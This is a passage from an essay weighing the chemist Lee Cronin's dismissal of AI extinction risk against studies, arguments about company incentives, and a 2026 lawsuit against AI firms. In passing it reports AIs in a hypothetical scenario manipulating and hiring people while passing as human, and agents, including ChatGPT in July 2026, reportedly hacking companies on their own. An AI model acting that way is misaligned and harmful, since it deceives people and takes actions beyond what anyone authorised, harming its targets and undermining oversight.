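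Even if all this is true, it applies to computers as much as to brains, since both are finite objects in the same universe. Cronin's argument therefore also requires that brains use the openness of the future in a way that computers can't. He could argue that engineers design digital chips to ignore tiny physical differences, so that a 0 stays a 0, whereas a brain may amplify them. But a computer can take random numbers from a physical source, such as electrical noise, and feed them into a model. The AI researcher Joscha Bach told Cronin in an argument about free will that randomness isn't enough. If Bach is right, Cronin needs to say what else brains have.

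Cronin's answer was "constrained opportunity", a phrase he said he was making up as he went along. He also said that a brain gets its stimulus from an environment that keeps surprising it. An AI agent that runs experiments or searches the web also gets surprises from outside. He hopes someone will design an experiment to show that the universe generates novelty, but a positive result would not show whether machines can generate it too.

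## The claims that risk talk is a religion, a distraction and good for business

Cronin also tries to explain why so many people fear something he thinks can't happen. In the 2023 conversation, he suggested that a new religion was forming, that there were bigger problems, and that technology companies might have their own reasons to encourage alarm. He moved quickly between these claims, though each needs different evidence.

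### A new religion

Cronin told the Lex Fridman Podcast that "we're observing the emergence of new religions". He meant both the people who say AI will cure everyone and the people who say it will kill everyone. In his view, we only have some powerful machine learning tools. He didn't think the believers were malicious, but he said Yudkowsky might really care and also "loves it". He joked that doomers had a job for another 20 years.

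Scholars noticed the resemblance to religion long before ChatGPT. "Apocalyptic AI", a 2008 article by Robert Geraci, discusses writers such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who imagined robots and AI bringing about a paradise. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council describes a pattern common to most end-time stories, in which people are unhappy with a corrupt world, a prophet warns of a cataclysm, and a period of suffering leaves only the worthy. Stories about AI follow a similar sequence, according to the essay, in which utopia follows upheaval.

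The religious pattern fits the optimists better than Cronin's main targets. In Shapira's scenario the worthy die with everyone else. But some people who fear AI also expect wonders from it if it goes well, and their view is closer to the pattern.

The comparison to religion could help explain how belief in AI extinction risk spreads. People may pick it up from friends, like the importance it gives their work, or find stories about the end of the world hard to forget. If so, the number of believers is weak evidence that they are right.

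Suppose you would put the risk at 5% before hearing what anyone else thought. If this many people would be twice as likely to worry when the danger was real as when it wasn't, learning that they are worried should roughly double your estimate:

(0.05 × 2) / (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5%

Cronin suspects that doomers would worry just as much whether or not the risk was real. If he is right, their worry is no reason to change an estimate of 5%, let alone lower it to his figure of zero. To justify a lower estimate, he has to go back to arguing about what AI can do.

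Cronin grew up in the 1970s and 1980s, when many adults were terrified of nuclear war, and he remembers being scared by *Threads*, a British film about one. Fear of nuclear war, like fear of AI, came with visions of the apocalypse, and it was a response to missiles that existed.

Fridman thought society needs some people who say we're all going to die. He guessed that when someone puts the chance at 95%, the message gets diluted as it spreads until the average person believes something like 0.03%, which he considered a proper level of concern. But if people picked their figures for the effect on the public, those figures wouldn't be honest forecasts, and Cronin would be right to ignore them.

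The philosopher Huw Price has replied to critics who, like Cronin, compare fear of AI extinction to a religion. In *Big bang, low bar*, Price (2024) argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers at the company Thiokol warned that cold weather could make the booster rockets' seals fail. A NASA official said he was "appalled" by their advice, Thiokol's managers overruled them, and all seven crew members died. Price concludes that disdain for the people raising an alarm is a danger sign.

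Cronin could answer that those engineers had designed the system and could say exactly how it would fail. Price accepts that their expertise was unusually clear-cut. He also accepts that his principle could forbid almost anything if someone imagined a big enough disaster, but says this doesn't matter here because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That won't persuade Cronin, who thinks they made those probabilities up.

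Price is more convincing when he argues that someone who wants us to stop watching for a danger needs to be much surer than someone who wants us to keep watching. As a very crude limit on acceptable risk, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. Calling the other side religious doesn't show that the risk from AI is below that limit.

### A distraction from present harms

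Cronin would rather people worried about fakery. On the podcast he said he wanted "authentic people, authentic data", and he also worried about people using AI to manipulate others. In an interview with ChemistryViews, he said he didn't really understand the "fear hype" but warned that AI can produce false data, models and conclusions. This matters a lot in his own field because a chemist who runs a made-up procedure might start a fire, as he pointed out on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 312*).

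By January 2026 his list had grown. Geeky Gadgets reports that it included propaganda, bias, and AI's effects on jobs and inequality, and that he thought exaggerated claims about superintelligence distracted from such problems.

Cronin proposes authenticating users and data so that people can tell whether they are dealing with a human. He didn't explain how this would work. A system that checks every user could make it hard to stay anonymous online, but it might help with the dangers he dismisses. The AIs in Shapira's scenario manipulate and hire people, which would be harder if they couldn't pass as human.

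If Cronin is right that talk of extinction is a distraction, people who hear it should become less concerned about AI's present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

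Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how big their impact would be. The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines on the average rating.

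| What people rated | Scale | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines did make people more worried about existential harm. The drop of 0.42 in May is the only result for immediate harm that points towards distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests you would expect three or four to look significant by luck. After they corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. It also did not reappear in the larger June sample. Even if the effect is real, it is less than half a point on a ten-point scale.

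People in every group thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm. So the public seems able to worry about both, and seems to rank them roughly as Cronin would.

The experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines, though, and years of coverage might have a different effect. They also didn't measure how ministers spend their time or how charities spend their money. An hour of a parliamentary hearing spent on superintelligence can't also be spent on fake users, so Cronin could be right that risk talk distracts institutions even if he is wrong that it distracts the public.

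Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) give Cronin some support, on different grounds. They argue that campaigns about extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is a good reason for campaigners to talk about nearer harms. But if people pay little attention to talk of extinction, it probably isn't distracting them much.

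### Who gains from alarm

Cronin's best-known remark about companies came after Fridman said that the scale of AI's possible impact was "pretty nerve wracking". Cronin replied, "But that's what the big companies want you to think." Fridman then clarified that he meant major consequences like those of social media, not the destruction of humanity. So Cronin was accusing the companies of exaggerating AI's importance, which is a more modest claim than saying they invented the fear of extinction.

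He then offered his "pet theory", wondering whether technology companies were drawing attention to the dangers of AI to cover up the harm that social media had done, particularly to teenagers. He prefaced this by saying that he respected many of the people involved, and he mentioned OpenAI and Meta.

OpenAI and Meta are poor examples. OpenAI's chief executive signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, but the company had no social network. Meta had Facebook and Instagram, but its chief AI scientist was LeCun, whose scepticism about AI doom Cronin was quoting with approval. Google is a better example, since it owns YouTube and the head of its AI lab signed the statement.

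Stronger versions of the theory don't depend on social media. An opinion piece in Flux argues that warning about a hypothetical threat costs AI companies much less than dealing with the harm they are causing now. Talk of enormous power may also attract investors. In the Associated Press story *AI Apocalypse?*, Geraci says that OpenAI's Sam Altman has "a financial incentive" to say that AGI is imminent. Large companies might also welcome strict rules, because they can afford lawyers that smaller rivals can't.

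But many of the people warning about AI don't sell it. Stuart Russell, whom Price cites as a leading voice, is a professor at Berkeley. Hinton left Google in 2023 and began a campaign to warn governments and the public, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Geoffrey Hinton vs. The End of the World* (2025) recounts. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies aren’t concerned with the AI endgame* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he also thinks the companies are too relaxed and focused on short-term profits.

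An independent warning can still be poorly supported, however. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI companies were moving too fast. Fortune (2026) criticised him for offering no emails, screenshots or specific examples of leaders ignoring signs of danger.

The companies' warnings became a legal liability on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the nonprofits want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. They allege that the companies have broken California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with property such as computer systems.

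The complaint relies partly on the companies' own acknowledgements that AI could one day destroy humanity. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said in 2025 that there was a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", and Elon Musk of SpaceX spoke in 2023 of "civilization destruction".

If the warnings were only a sales technique, they now look like a risky one. The lawsuit doesn't prove that the executives were sincere, because a statement made to attract investors can still lead to a lawsuit years later. Some chief executives have also supported slowing AI down, according to Swenson, but that is weak evidence of sincerity until a company actually slows down. The complaint is stronger evidence against the distraction claim, because it cites both cyberattacks that have already happened and the possible end of humanity, and the groups behind it work on consumer protection and online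 safety.

Cronin has commercial interests too. He runs Chemify, which had almost 140 employees and twelve customers when he appeared on The Jim Rutt Show, and he said he expected it to become a $100 billion company. He also expected drug regulators to resist his plan to make medicines in the same automated plants that discover them. These interests don't show that he is wrong, but a critic could easily use them to claim that he opposes AI regulation because he wants less regulation in general, or that he talks down chatbots because he sells a more reliable way to automate chemistry.

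A motive is a reason to check someone's claims more carefully. In the *Challenger* case, Thiokol's managers had a customer to please, but their decision was wrong because of how cold affected the seals.

### Excel and nerve agents

Cronin compared regulating AI to regulating Excel, but about seven minutes later he said he was happy to have his own systems regulated.

Cronin fears that rules will hold back knowledge, and he thought some of the people pushing for them didn't believe in AI doom themselves. When people ask about the consequences of his own research, he asks about the consequences of not doing it, which is a fair question if the research might lead to new medicines. He also pointed out that good intentions can backfire, giving the example of cleaner air, which he said had sped up global warming because soot and sulphur particles had been keeping the planet cooler.

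The two remarks can fit together. Cronin could consistently support leaving research and general-purpose software alone, punishing people who use them to do harm, and restricting access to a tool only when someone can explain how it would cause serious harm. On this view, we should prosecute an accountant who commits fraud with a spreadsheet, but we don't need to license spreadsheets. A chemistry robot is different because a chemist can explain how a machine that makes medicines could also make nerve agents. Cronin already acts on this distinction. He told Rutt that Chemify keeps its robots in its own facilities partly for safety, and that people generally shouldn't own such machines outside a research setting.

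But this position allows more AI regulation than Cronin seems to want. Swenson reports that AI agents have hacked companies and government websites, and that in July 2026 OpenAI's ChatGPT broke into another AI company "on its own", which Excel has never done. If a machine's intentions always come from people, as Cronin argues, and no user intended the break-in, the developers are the obvious people to hold responsible. A rule requiring them to prevent such break-ins would be much like the regulation he said he was happy to accept for his own systems.

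He also said he would love "the AI crowd" to learn from the people who deal with chemical and biological weapons, because they have agreed that certain things are bad and nobody should do them. The Chemical Weapons Convention does much more than punish misuse. It bans countries from developing or stockpiling the weapons, and its inspectors visit ordinary chemical plants that could make them. An equivalent for AI might send inspectors into data centres before anyone had misused a model, which would be far stricter than treating AI like Excel.
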